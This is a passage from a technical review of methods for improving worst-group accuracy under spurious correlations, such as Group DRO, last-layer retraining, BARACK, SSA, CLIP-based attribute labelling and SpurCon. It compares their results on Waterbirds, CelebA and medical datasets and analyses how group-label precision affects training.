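
LaBonte and colleagues also tried last-layer retraining with no group labels, even for tuning. They trained on 95% of the data and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, with the classes balanced. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on all the data. It failed on MultiNLI, where training seems to require every example. They could not explain why it worked on the other datasets.

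### Training on the annotated subset alone

The most direct use of the annotations is to run Group DRO on only the annotated examples, which Sohoni and colleagues call Subset-GDRO. Their theory slightly favours this method. With $m$ annotated examples and a rarest group of share $q$, their bound on the excess worst-group loss is $\tilde O(1/\sqrt{qm})$ for Subset-GDRO and $\tilde O(1/(q\sqrt m))$ for the basic version of BARACK. The second bound is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt q$, or about 11 for CelebA.

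The experiments support the opposite conclusion. Both methods in the table had the same annotated examples, with an equal number from each group, plus a validation set of the same size.

| Annotated training examples per group | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: Subset-GDRO | 76.4 ± 3.6% | 83.9 ± 1.4% | 86.9 ± 1.0% | – |
| Waterbirds: BARACK | 83.0 ± 5.9% | 86.9 ± 2.3% | 89.6 ± 0.9% | – |
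| CelebA: Subset-GDRO | 56.9 ± 13.1% | 75.5 ± 5.9% | 76.6 ± 4.4% | 79.0 ± 4.4% |
| CelebA: BARACK | 81.1 ± 3.2% | 83.0 ± 4.1% | 83.8 ± 2.7% | 84.3 ± 2.0% |

BARACK won at every level, and on CelebA it did better with 8 photos per group than Subset-GDRO did with 64. On a set of handwritten digits in which one digit was rare, Subset-GDRO reached 89.6% with 64 examples of each digit, compared with 97.4% for BARACK and 93.4% for plain ERM on the full training set. The bounds are upper limits that leave out constants, so they don't contradict these results, but they are a poor guide to choosing a method.

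Lokhande and colleagues' version of Subset-GDRO did even worse, at 40% on CelebA with 62 annotated blond men. Their annotated photos were a random sample with few blond men, while Sohoni and colleagues sampled the same number from each group. Lokhande and colleagues also drew batches at random and tuned mainly for overall accuracy.

Subset-GDRO fails because it has to adapt a whole network to a few hundred examples. DFR and CROIS avoid this by learning their features from the full training set. With 5% of CelebA's validation split, which contains about nine blond men, CROIS scored well above Subset-GDRO with 64 blond men. The unannotated examples are therefore clearly valuable, but their class labels may be enough. Subset-GDRO's failure is a reason to train on these examples, but it is weak evidence about whether to guess their groups.

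### When the last layer is not enough

Retraining the last layer can only reweight features the network already has. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network sometimes discards important attributes before its last layer. They trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. Group DRO with pseudo-labels avoids this limitation because it trains the whole network. That may add little in practice, since Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work in which ERM's features were highly competitive with those learned by Group DRO.

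DFR also depends on where the annotated examples come from. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) compared SSA with a version of DFR that retrains the last layer on the training set, using its group labels. This version had more group labels than SSA but scored lower on CelebA (80.7% against 89.8%) and on a set of coloured digits (59.8% against 71.1%). It scored slightly higher only on Waterbirds (90.2% against 89.0%). Kirichenko and colleagues had also found that DFR works much better with examples the network has not trained on, so a developer using DFR should keep the annotated subset out of the first stage.

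A small annotated subset may also fail to represent the minority group. Jo and colleagues changed CelebA so that no blond men in the training set wore glasses and all blond men in the test set did. Worst-group accuracy fell from 80.7% to 50.3% for DFR, and from 89.3% to 59.8% for Group DRO with true labels. When they rotated the minority group of the coloured digits by 90 degrees at test time, DFR lost 32 points and Group DRO only 7.

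Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that DFR has a similar weakness, which worsens with several shortcuts at once. Two classes and three binary attributes make sixteen groups, some of which may have hardly any annotated members. Their method creates new minority examples by altering an image until the classifier changes its prediction. A person or another model then checks whether the class has really changed, and the image is added to the training set with the correct label. They report better results than DFR and Group DRO on five datasets.

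Propagated labels might help in these conditions, because they let the classifier train on every minority example in the training set. In CelebA, the training set has over seven times as many of these examples as the validation split. But neither team tested SSA on the shifted data or with several shortcuts, and a predictor trained on a narrow sample of blond men could also miss unusual ones.

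## Does the group predictor need the unannotated data?

SSA trains its group predictor on both annotated and unannotated examples. Using the unannotated examples adds hours of computation and requires group-wise thresholds and a three-way split to keep the predictor from reinforcing its own mistakes. All of this is unnecessary if a predictor trained only on the annotated examples labels the rest equally well.

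### A predictor trained on the annotated examples alone

Sohoni and colleagues use this simpler predictor in BARACK. They train a network on the annotated examples to predict groups, and assign every other training example its most likely group. They then train the final classifier with group DRO, using these predicted groups and the true groups of the annotated examples.

With eight annotated photos per group, the predictor has only 32 training photos for Waterbirds or CelebA. It goes through them up to 4,000 times, with random crops and flips. It also trains with Group DRO so that it learns to recognize every group.

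The predictor also takes the class label as an input. The network computes a score $f_g(x)$ for each group, and BARACK combines it with the frequency $P(g \mid y)$ of the group within the known class:

$$\hat p(g \mid x, y) = \frac{P(g \mid y)\, e^{f_g(x)}}{\sum_{g'} P(g' \mid y)\, e^{f_{g'}(x)}}$$

A group from another class has a frequency of zero, so its probability is zero. For a photo of a waterbird, the predictor only has to choose between a land and a water background. The annotated subset in the experiments has the same number of examples from each group. If the frequencies come from that subset, they are equal within a class and cancel out, so the class label only rules out impossible groups.

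In Sohoni and colleagues' experiments, removing the class input from the group predictor lowered the final classifier's worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, often by ten points or more. The predictor's own worst-group accuracy fell by up to 20 points. The researchers suggest that the class label lets the network focus on the background, because it no longer has to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds in the same forest.

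SSA and PG-DRO already get much of this benefit because they predict only the attribute and take the class from the dataset, so they can't put a landbird in a waterbird group either. The experiment is a good reason to use the known class somewhere, but it doesn't show that SSA or PG-DRO would improve if their networks took the class as an input.

The four datasets are Waterbirds, CelebA, U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10. In U-MNIST, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five. The groups are the ten digits, and the training set keeps only 5% of the eights. In U-CIFAR10, the task is to tell animals from vehicles in the small photos of CIFAR-10. The groups are its ten categories, and the training set keeps only 5% of the airplanes. The table shows worst-group accuracy when BARACK has 32 annotated examples per group for training and 32 for validation.

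| Method | U-MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.4 ± 0.5% | 60.6 ± 3.3% | 39.7 ± 3.0% | 88.4 ± 1.4% |
| JTT | 96.2 ± 0.7% | 88.0 ± 0.7% | 77.8 ± 2.0% | 89.0 ± 4.7% |
| EIIL | 97.2 ± 0.5% | 87.3 ± 4.2% | 81.3 ± 1.4% | 85.3 ± 1.4% |
| BARACK | 96.9 ± 0.9% | 89.6 ± 0.9% | 83.8 ± 2.7% | 94.5 ± 1.1% |
| Group DRO, all true labels | 98.6 ± 0.2% | 90.9 ± 0.2% | 89.3 ± 0.9% | 97.0 ± 0.3% |
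| *BARACK's group predictor* | 87.7 ± 5.4% | 91.5 ± 1.1% | 85.9 ± 0.3% | 67.9 ± 2.6% |

The last row gives the predictor's lowest per-group accuracy. BARACK beat JTT and EIIL on three datasets and roughly matched EIIL on U-MNIST, although JTT and EIIL could use the whole annotated validation split for tuning. It came within about three points of full annotation on every dataset except CelebA.

BARACK needs 64 annotated photos of blond men from CelebA, half of them for validation. To find them, an annotator would have to look through roughly 1,100 photos of blond people.

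### Conflicting results

Sohoni and colleagues also trained the predictor with the unannotated data, using FixMatch and keeping the class label as an input. On U-CIFAR10, with eight annotated examples per group, this raised the predictor's worst-group accuracy from 42.9% to 83.7% and the final classifier's from 90.4% to 94.0%. The purely supervised version needed 32 annotated examples per group to do as well. They also show that, under suitable conditions, using the unannotated data makes the bound on the worst-group loss depend much less on the number of annotated examples.

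This effect is large, but it comes from a single dataset that suits the technique. Sohoni and colleagues note that FixMatch performs especially well on CIFAR-10. FixMatch also trains on heavily distorted copies of the images and uses its own loss instead of Group DRO, so some of the gain may come from those changes rather than from the unannotated data.

Using the unannotated photos improved the SSA group predictor's recall for blond men. But Nam and colleagues did not run Group DRO on labels from a predictor trained only on annotated photos, so we can't tell from their results how much the final classifier gained.

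Ghosal and Li did make this comparison, and found little or no benefit from the unannotated data. The next table gives the final classifier's worst-group accuracy for each source of group labels, when trained using Group DRO with most-likely labels and using PG-DRO with soft membership. The last row uses no annotated photos, and takes its labels from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions.

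| Source of the group labels | Waterbirds: Group DRO | Waterbirds: PG-DRO | CelebA: Group DRO | CelebA: PG-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Full validation split* | | | | |
| Annotated photos only | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| With unannotated photos | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| *5% of the validation split* | | | | |
| Annotated photos only | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| With unannotated photos | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
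| *No annotations* | | | | |
| CLIP | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

With the full split, the unannotated photos appear to raise the Group DRO score by about a point. With 5% of the split, where they should matter most, they appear to lower it by up to a point. But the scores for the semi-supervised labels are the ones Nam and colleagues published for SSA, so these differences may be due to tuning as much as to the labels.

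The PG-DRO columns allow a fairer comparison, because Ghosal and Li trained all of those classifiers. The semi-supervised labels tied on Waterbirds and trailed on CelebA, by 0.2 points with the full split and 1.6 points with 5% of it. The standard deviations on CelebA were about one point over three runs, so even the larger gap is weak evidence that the extra data did harm.

The accuracy of the labels shows a similar pattern. On Waterbirds with 5% of the split, the supervised predictor found 96.4% of the waterbirds on land and the semi-supervised one found 91.1%, a difference of only three photos out of 56. The supervised predictor was also ahead on landbirds on land (89.4% against 83.7%, a difference of about 200 photos), but it was behind on both groups with a water background, by one point for landbirds and about three for waterbirds.

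SSA's predictor learns from only half of the annotated subset. Ghosal and Li mention no such split, so their supervised predictor may have had the advantage of learning from twice as many annotated photos.

### Possible reasons for the difference

No experiment isolates why the unannotated data helped on U-CIFAR10 but not on Waterbirds or CelebA, so any explanation is an inference. The most obvious explanation is that the supervised predictor had more room to improve on U-CIFAR10. With eight examples per group, it recognized less than half of the worst group. On Waterbirds, the supervised predictor with 5% of the split was already right for at least 89% of every group.

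Pretraining may explain that head start. All these predictors for Waterbirds and CelebA start from networks trained on large image collections, whose features may already separate forests from lakes and men from women. If so, a few dozen annotated examples would be enough to find the right combination of features, and thousands of unannotated photos would add little.

A test with weaker pretraining partly supports this explanation. Sohoni and colleagues replaced the usual starting network, trained on labelled photos, with RotNet, which had only learned to recognize how far an image had been rotated. On Waterbirds, BARACK's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.6% to 73.3%. Group DRO with true labels fell less, from 90.9% to 79.6%, so the accuracy lost by having few annotations grew from about one point to six. Data augmentation reduced this gap to two points. On CelebA, BARACK did no worse with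 RotNet (84.4%, compared with 83.8%). Sohoni and colleagues did not try FixMatch with RotNet, which would have been the most direct test.

The unannotated data may also be less reliable when the dataset contains a shortcut. In CelebA, pseudo-labels can reinforce the link between blond hair and women, so SSA leaves out almost all of the unannotated photos while training its predictor. U-CIFAR10 has a rare group but no separate attribute that misleads the predictor this way.

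Finally, better group labels may not improve the final classifier by much. On U-CIFAR10, a gain of 41 points in the predictor's worst-group accuracy produced a gain of less than 4 points in the final classifier. If CelebA behaved similarly, the 7 points of recall that SSA gained with 5% of the split would improve the final classifier by less than a point, too little to detect in three runs.

The setup of the supervised predictor seems to matter at least as much. On CelebA, BARACK with 32 annotated photos per group scored 5.5 points below full annotation, while Ghosal and Li's supervised labels with 5% of the split scored only 1.2 points below. Their random sample contained far fewer blond men but nearly 1,000 photos in total, against BARACK's 256. The many non-blond men in the sample probably helped, since a predictor can also learn from them to recognize men.

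### Labels from a written description

If pretrained features already reveal the attribute, a person may only need to name it. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and text to represent an image and a matching description by similar vectors. Ghosal and Li write a short description $t_a$ for each attribute value, such as "male" and "female", and compute

$$\hat p(a \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s(x, t_a)/T)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(s(x, t_{a'})/T)}$$

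where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the two vectors and $T$ is a constant that controls how decisive the probabilities are. This is *zero-shot* labelling, because CLIP sees no annotated examples of the task. It took about 12 minutes for Waterbirds and 36 for CelebA, compared with 7.3 and 5.2 hours for the semi-supervised predictor on the same machine.

The results were about as good as those with a small annotated subset. With CLIP's labels, Group DRO reached 87.6% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA, slightly above its scores with 5% of the validation split. Ghosal and Li write that PG-DRO also did better with CLIP on both datasets, but their own numbers show it 0.6 points worse on CelebA. They list this version as using no group labels, but they also say they select models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and they don't explain which labels they used for this in the CLIP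 experiments.

On Waterbirds, CLIP labelled the background less accurately when the bird was outside its usual habitat. It was right for 97.3% of landbirds on land and 98.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 88.6% of landbirds on water and 83.9% of waterbirds on land. Ghosal and Li attribute the lowest score to ambiguous backgrounds that a simple description doesn't capture. But the land backgrounds for both kinds of bird come from the same photo collection, so ambiguity alone would not explain why CLIP mislabelled 16% of them behind waterbirds and under 3% behind landbirds. CLIP seems to have inferred the background partly from the bird.

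Later evaluations also found that labelling accuracy depends heavily on the attribute. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses CLIP's attribute labels to reweight training examples. It reports worst-group labelling accuracies of 72.0%, 97.1% and 85.3% for a large version of CLIP. These appear to be for the background behind a bird, gender in face photos, and environments, respectively.

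CLIP is still better at labelling backgrounds than at classifying the birds. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that the same large version had a worst-group accuracy of 26.5% when used directly as a Waterbirds classifier. Using descriptions that named both the bird and the background gave 25.4%, although similar descriptions raised accuracy on CelebA from 27.0% to 66.9%. For Waterbirds, it makes sense to use CLIP only to label the background and to train a separate classifier with the known classes.

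A larger model may not solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) studies how the size, architecture and training data of vision-language models affect their zero-shot performance on the worst group. The paper covers class prediction, but a model that confuses correlated features could make the same mistake when it labels an attribute.

Written descriptions have an advantage when there are several shortcuts. For example, two classes and two binary attributes make eight groups. Four descriptions, one for each attribute value, are enough to label them all, while an annotated subset needs examples from all eight.

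Someone still has to know which attribute to describe, though software can help with this too. *ViG-Bias* (2024) builds on B2T. B2T generates keywords for possible biases, uses CLIP to assign examples to the resulting groups, and retrains the classifier with Group DRO. *ViG-Bias* adds a visual explanation of the classifier's predictions before the keyword step, and the resulting keywords led to better worst-group accuracy.

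### Labels from generated images

Example images can replace the written description, and they need not come from the dataset. In *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated 50 images for each attribute value with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. For Waterbirds, they prompted the model for photos of bamboo trees, broadleaf trees, oceans and lakes.

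Concept DRO first trains an ERM classifier on the whole training set and uses its internal features to represent every image. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of generated images, which gives a direction in feature space from water to land. Each training photo gets a score for how closely its features align with that direction, and a mixture of two bell curves fitted to the scores divides the photos into two groups. Unlike BARACK, Concept DRO uses the unannotated photos, but it learns features from their class labels instead of training on guessed groups.

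Concept DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, about one point below Group DRO with true labels on both. It also used the predicted groups to select the final model, so it needed no group annotations even for tuning. The predicted labels were far from perfect, with an average precision of 78.0% and an average recall of 78.5% on CelebA.

Success on Waterbirds depended on knowing what the photos look like. When Yang and colleagues used only the prompts "a photo of a land background" and "a photo of a water background", worst-group accuracy fell to 53.1%, below the 62.6% of ERM. Prompts about the birds' habitats gave 80.1%. On CelebA, replacing "celebrity face" with "person" in the prompt lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 75.6%. A developer without group annotations would have trouble noticing such a failure, because the labels used to check the model would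 also be wrong.

### Ten examples per group

Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, return to annotated examples from the dataset itself, but train no predictor at all. They designed their method mainly for medical images. An expert picks 10 examples from each group, which makes 20 for each attribute value when there are two classes. A frozen pretrained network turns each image into a vector, and the average of the 20 vectors is the *prototype* $\mu_a$ for that value. Every other image, with vector $z$, gets the label

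$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \frac{z \cdot \mu_a}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert \mu_a \rVert}$$

which is the value with the most similar prototype. Each prototype contains equal numbers from each class, so features of the class should largely cancel when the method compares them. More examples per group brought only marginal gains on Waterbirds.

Nadir and colleagues tested the labels on Waterbirds and two medical datasets, CheXpert and ISIC 2020. The CheXpert task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the attribute is a support device such as a chest tube. The ISIC 2020 task is to detect skin cancer, and the attribute is a ruler in the photo. They measured label quality by AUC, the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it. The AUC was 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% on CheXpert and 80.9% on ISIC 2020.

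The CheXpert score is less impressive than it looks, because devices and collapsed lungs nearly always occur together. In the training and validation images, predicting a device whenever the lung had collapsed, without using the X-ray, would give an AUC of about 97.4%. Despite their high AUC, the prototypes also had low recall in a minority group. These images include 690 collapsed lungs without a device, but the prototypes assigned only 307 images to that group, so they missed at least 383.

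The labels were still useful. Nadir and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the frozen features, first without group labels and then with each predicted group weighted equally. SpurCon adds a small network trained to give similar representations to images of the same class. It puts the most weight on pairs from the same patient (or, in Waterbirds, the same species) that differ in the predicted attribute. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

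| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no group labels | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Linear classifier, predicted groups balanced | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | 87.1 ± 0.8% | 73.0 ± 0.6% | 65.0 ± 3.8% |

Most of the improvement came from balancing the predicted groups, particularly on the medical datasets. SpurCon with 40 annotated photos scores the same on Waterbirds as SSA with 60, but the two used different pretrained networks. Nadir and colleagues did not compare their prototypes with a trained group predictor, so the experiments don't show which would label the same images better.

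They also corrupted some of the labels on ISIC 2020. With mistakes in 10% of the expert's annotations, worst-group accuracy barely changed (64.0%), and with mistakes in 20% it fell to 58.9%. Corrupting the predicted labels lowered accuracy more, to 60.8% with 10% corrupted and 54.7% with 20%. The balanced linear classifier did better than that last figure, reaching 58.6% with the uncorrupted predictions.

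A wrong annotation affects only one of the 20 images behind a prototype, while a wrong predicted label is used directly in training, which would explain why the expert's mistakes mattered less. But the comparison is imprecise, because the standard deviations were about four points and the smallest group in the test set had only 27 images. If that was the worst group, a single image changed the score by 3.7 points.

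## How wrong labels fill the predicted minority group

A group predictor can label nearly every example correctly and still produce a predicted minority group in which many examples belong to another group. CelebA's training set contains 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. If a predictor labels 95% of each group correctly, it identifies 1,318 of the men but also labels 1,144 of the women as men, so only 54% of the people it labels as blond men are men.

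Nam et al. and Sohoni et al. report their predictors' recall, which is the share of each true group that is labelled correctly. Recall doesn't reveal this problem because it leaves out the examples wrongly assigned to a group, which precision takes into account.

### From recall to precision

Let $n_m$ and $n_w$ be the numbers of blond men and blond women, and $R_m$ and $R_w$ the predictor's recall for each. Hair colour is known for every photo, so only blond women can enter the group of blond men by mistake. The share of true members in that group is

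$$\text{precision} = \frac{R_m\, n_m}{R_m\, n_m + (1 - R_w)\, n_w}$$

There are 16.5 blond women for every blond man. Each additional 1% of blond women mislabelled as men therefore adds 229 women to the predicted group of blond men, a sixth of the true group's size.

Nam and colleagues did not publish the precision of SSA's predictor. The estimates below combine their recalls with the group sizes, on the assumption that the recalls hold across the whole training set.

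| Predictor on CelebA | Recall for blond men | Men found | Women labelled as men | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *10% of the validation split* | | | | |
| Annotated photos only | 70.4% | 976 | 686 | 59% |
| Fixed threshold | 76.4% | 1,060 | 275 | 79% |
| Group-wise thresholds (SSA) | 83.6% | 1,160 | 1,121 | 51% |
| *5% of the validation split* | | | | |
| Annotated photos only | 68.7% | 953 | 847 | 53% |
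| Fixed threshold | 67.8% | 940 | 366 | 72% |
| Group-wise thresholds (SSA) | 75.7% | 1,050 | 1,670 | 39% |

SSA introduced group-wise thresholds to protect blond men. These thresholds yield the most correctly identified men but also the least pure group. With 5% of the split, the predicted group included 110 more men than with the fixed threshold, but also about 1,300 more women, or 12 for each extra man. With 10%, it included between eight and nine more women for each extra man.

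Considering precision as well as recall also makes ordinary pseudo-labelling look better. At the 5% level, it slightly reduced recall for blond men but more than halved the number of women labelled as men. At the 10% level, it improved both measures.

Part of the difference between the two kinds of threshold may come from a shifted cut-off. SSA's quota evens out the numbers of blond men and women in the pseudo-label loss, which inflates the predicted odds of "man", as oversampling does. If this is the main cause, SSA could recover some precision without retraining the predictor by labelling a blond person as a man only when the predicted probability is well above 50%. Nam and colleagues report recall only when each example gets its most likely label, so their figures aren't enough to test this.

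These results also don't show which predictor is better for the final classifier, because Nam and colleagues give no worst-group accuracy for the fixed threshold. SSA's worst-group accuracy was about three points lower with 5% of the split than with 10%, but recall and precision fell too, so either could explain the drop.

Ghosal and Li scored slightly higher than SSA with a predictor trained only on the annotated photos. This would fit the view that a purer group makes up for lower recall, but the difference is too small to tell.

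### What missed and false members do to the loss

Two kinds of labelling error can distort a group's average loss. Let $c$ be the share of false members in the predicted group (one minus precision) and $m$ the share of true members that the predictor misses (one minus recall). Let $A$ be the average loss on the true members it finds, $F$ the average on the false members and $M$ the average on the missed ones. The predicted group's loss is $(1-c)A + cF$, and the true group's loss is $(1-m)A + mM$. Subtracting gives

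$$\hat L - L = c\,(F - A) + m\,(A - M)$$

The missed members change the average only if they are harder or easier to classify than the members the predictor finds. If SSA misses a random quarter of the blond men, the average over the remaining 1,050 is still unbiased, but its sampling error is about 15% larger.

A blond man whom SSA labels as a woman loses influence over training. At the 5% level, SSA's labels put 2,720 people in the blond men's group and about 21,500 in the blond women's group. If Group DRO gives the two groups equal weight, a mislabelled man counts about an eighth as much as one labelled correctly. This matters most if the mislabelled men are of a distinct kind, such as men with long hair, because the classifier then learns little from them.

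False members distort the average even if the errors are random, because blond women are easier to classify. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues misclassified 52.8% of blond men and 10.9% of blond women. If the mislabelled women are typical, the error rate in SSA's predicted group of blond men is

$$0.39 \times 52.8\% + 0.61 \times 10.9\% \approx 27\%$$

The group therefore looks only about half as bad as it is. With the fixed threshold, the figure would be 41%.

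This dilution can lead Group DRO to favour the wrong group. Suppose the classifier later in training misclassifies 20% of blond men, 8% of blond women and 13% of non-blond women. The predicted group of blond men then has an error rate of about 12.6%, slightly below the 13% for non-blond women. If the losses follow the same order, Group DRO shifts weight to the non-blond women, and blond men remain the group with the highest error rate.

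Precision also limits how much weight the true members can get. Even if Group DRO puts all its weight on the predicted group, the men in it receive only 39% of the total, and the women receive the rest. The women affect training less than their share of the weight suggests, though, because an example that the classifier already gets right with high confidence has a small gradient and hardly changes the network.

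False members also weaken Group DRO's size correction, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$. The predicted group has 2,720 members instead of 1,387, so the correction is about 29% too small.

### Why an impure group can still help

A predicted group is useful because it contains a much larger share of minority members than the rest of its class. In CelebA's training set, men make up 5.7% of all blond people but 39% of the blond people SSA labels as men at the 5% level. They make up only 1.6% of those it labels as women.

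The formula for precision is easier to interpret as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{n_m}{n_w} \times \frac{R_m}{1 - R_w}$$

SSA labels 75.7% of blond men as men, but it also labels 7.3% of blond women as men, about a tenth of that rate. Because there are roughly 16 blond women for every blond man, the group it labels as blond men contains about 1.6 women for every man.

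That enrichment keeps Group DRO pointed in the right direction within the blond class. Let $p$ be the precision and $s$ the share of men among the people labelled as blond women. If the errors are random within each true group, the difference between the losses of the two predicted groups is

$$\hat L_m - \hat L_w = (p - s)\,(L_m - L_w)$$

where $L_m$ and $L_w$ are the losses of the true groups. As long as $p$ exceeds $s$, the predicted men's group has the higher loss whenever the true one does, and the two predicted losses are equal only when the true ones are. SSA's labels at the 5% level shrink the difference to 37% of its true size, and the fixed-threshold labels would shrink it to 70%. Wrong labels therefore weaken the signal without reversing it, although the comparison with non-blond people can still go wrong.

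Waterbirds is a more extreme case. With 5% of the dataset's validation split, SSA's predictor correctly identified 85.1% of landbirds on land, so about 520 of the 3,498 photos would enter the predicted group of landbirds on water. The true group has only 184 photos. Even if the predictor found all of them, its precision for that group would be 26%. The final classifier still reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.1%.

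CLIP's labels for the same dataset would give that group a precision of about 63%, and Ghosal and Li's Group DRO classifier trained on them scored 87.6%. The precision is more than twice as high, but the score is only half a point higher. The comparison is rough, since the final classifier's worst group may have been waterbirds on land instead, but it suggests that Group DRO can tolerate many false members.

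Enrichment also explains why methods without a trained group predictor can work. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, train a classifier briefly and then send the examples it misclassifies to a separate "hard" branch of a tree-shaped network. They assume that the early classifier's output matches the spurious attribute for a share $1 - \epsilon$ of the examples. If a share $\rho$ of the examples follow the usual pairing of class and attribute, Bayes' rule gives the share of minority examples among the misclassified ones:

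$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

This is the precision formula again, with a recall of $1-\epsilon$ in every group. With the paper's values for Waterbirds, $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, true minority examples make up 72% of the predicted minority group, 14 times their 5% share of the data. The result depends heavily on $\epsilon$, and would fall to 32% at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

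The groups on CelebA were much less pure. The finished tree sent 73.3% of blond men to the hard branch of the blond class and 74.2% of blond women to the easy branch. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.1%, so it must have classified at least that share of blond women as blond. Since only 74.2% went to the easy branch, at least 12% must have gone to the hard branch with the men. With the training set's proportions of blond women and men, the hard branch would contain about 2,700 blond women and 1,000 blond men, so men would make up at most 27% of the blond people in it.

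The tree nevertheless came within about three points of the 89.3% that Garg and colleagues list for Group DRO on CelebA, without using any group labels. It trains a separate output for each branch instead of reweighting group losses, so this result doesn't show that Group DRO would do as well with groups this impure. Garg and colleagues warn that if even a small fraction of a large group is misrouted into a hard branch, it can outnumber the true minority there.

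### A guarantee that fails for rare groups

Theorem 1 in *BARACK* limits how much wrong most-likely labels can cost. Its bound on the excess worst-group loss has the same form as the one for sampled labels in Theorem 3:

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the predictor's highest error rate in any true group, $q$ the share of the rarest group and $n$ the number of training examples. The proof starts by limiting the share of false members. Let $z$ be an example's true group and $\tilde z$ its predicted group. By Bayes' rule,

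$$P(z \ne g \mid \tilde z = g) = \frac{\sum_{g' \ne g} P(\tilde z = g \mid z = g')\, P(z = g')}{P(\tilde z = g)} \;\le\; \frac{r}{q\,(1-r)}$$

The numerator is at most $r$, because the predictor assigns at most a share $r$ of any other group's members to group $g$. The denominator is at least $q(1-r)$, because group $g$ has size at least $q$ and the predictor correctly labels at least a share $1-r$ of its members.

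This limit also bounds the error in the group loss. If every loss lies between 0 and $B$, neither $F - A$ nor $A - M$ in the earlier formula can exceed $B$ in size, so the predicted and true group losses differ by at most $B(c + m)$. The missed share $m$ is at most $r$, which is smaller than the limit on $c$, so the difference is at most $2B\,r/(q(1-r))$. Sohoni and colleagues split the terms differently and get a factor of 3 instead of 2, but this doesn't affect the theorem, which leaves out constants.

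The training set adds sampling error. A predicted group contains at least about $q(1-r)n$ examples, so its average training loss differs from its expected loss by about $1/\sqrt{qn}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Let $\delta$ be the total error in any group's loss from both sources.

It remains to show that minimizing slightly wrong losses gives a nearly optimal classifier. Let $f(\theta)$ be the true worst-group loss and $\tilde f(\theta)$ the one that training minimizes, with minimizers $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$. The two functions never differ by more than $\delta$, so

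$$f(\tilde\theta) \;\le\; \tilde f(\tilde\theta) + \delta \;\le\; \tilde f(\theta^*) + \delta \;\le\; f(\theta^*) + 2\delta$$

The middle step holds because $\tilde\theta$ minimizes $\tilde f$. Substituting the two parts of $\delta$ gives the theorem.

This bound is uninformative on CelebA. Blond men are 0.85% of the training set, so the limit on the share of false members stays below 100% only if $r$ is below about 0.85%. BARACK's predictor, trained with 32 annotated photos per group, was 85.9% accurate on its worst group, so $r$ is about 14% and the limit is 1,900%. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak unless the predictor is close to perfect.

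The limit is loose partly because the proof ignores the class information available to the predictor. The proof allows people from any other group to be mislabelled as blond men, but BARACK never assigns a non-blond person to a blond group. Men make up 5.7% of blond people, and when the same limit is applied to blond people alone, it stays below 100% for error rates up to about 5.4%.

If the denominator also includes the false members, the limit stays below 100%. With a 14% error rate for both blond groups, the predictor would correctly label 1,191 men and mislabel 3,226 women as men, so at most 73% of the predicted group would be false members. The limit is now meaningful, but still too high to guarantee much.

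The rest of the looseness comes from allowing for the worst possible losses, where the classifier has the maximum loss on every true member and zero loss on every false one. BARACK's final worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.8%, far better than that case would allow. The theorem correctly identifies $r/q$ as the quantity that makes rare groups vulnerable, but it doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by using a given predictor.

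### The gap between inferred and true groups

Wrong group labels do cause substantial harm in some experiments. Han and Zou (2024) argue in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* that researchers have concentrated on robust training and neglected the accuracy of the group labels. Their method, GIC, infers the spurious attribute without training on annotations of it, but needs a comparison dataset whose group proportions differ from the training set's.

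GIC looks for an attribute with two properties. It should predict the class well in the training set, and its relationship to the class should change in the comparison set. With $y$ the class and $\hat a$ the inferred attribute, GIC minimizes

$$H(y, \hat a) \;-\; \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat a)\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and would be lowest if the attribute copied the class. The second term rewards a difference between the two datasets, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. This term favours the background because a bird's shape indicates the same class in both datasets, while the background appears with a different mixture of classes in each.

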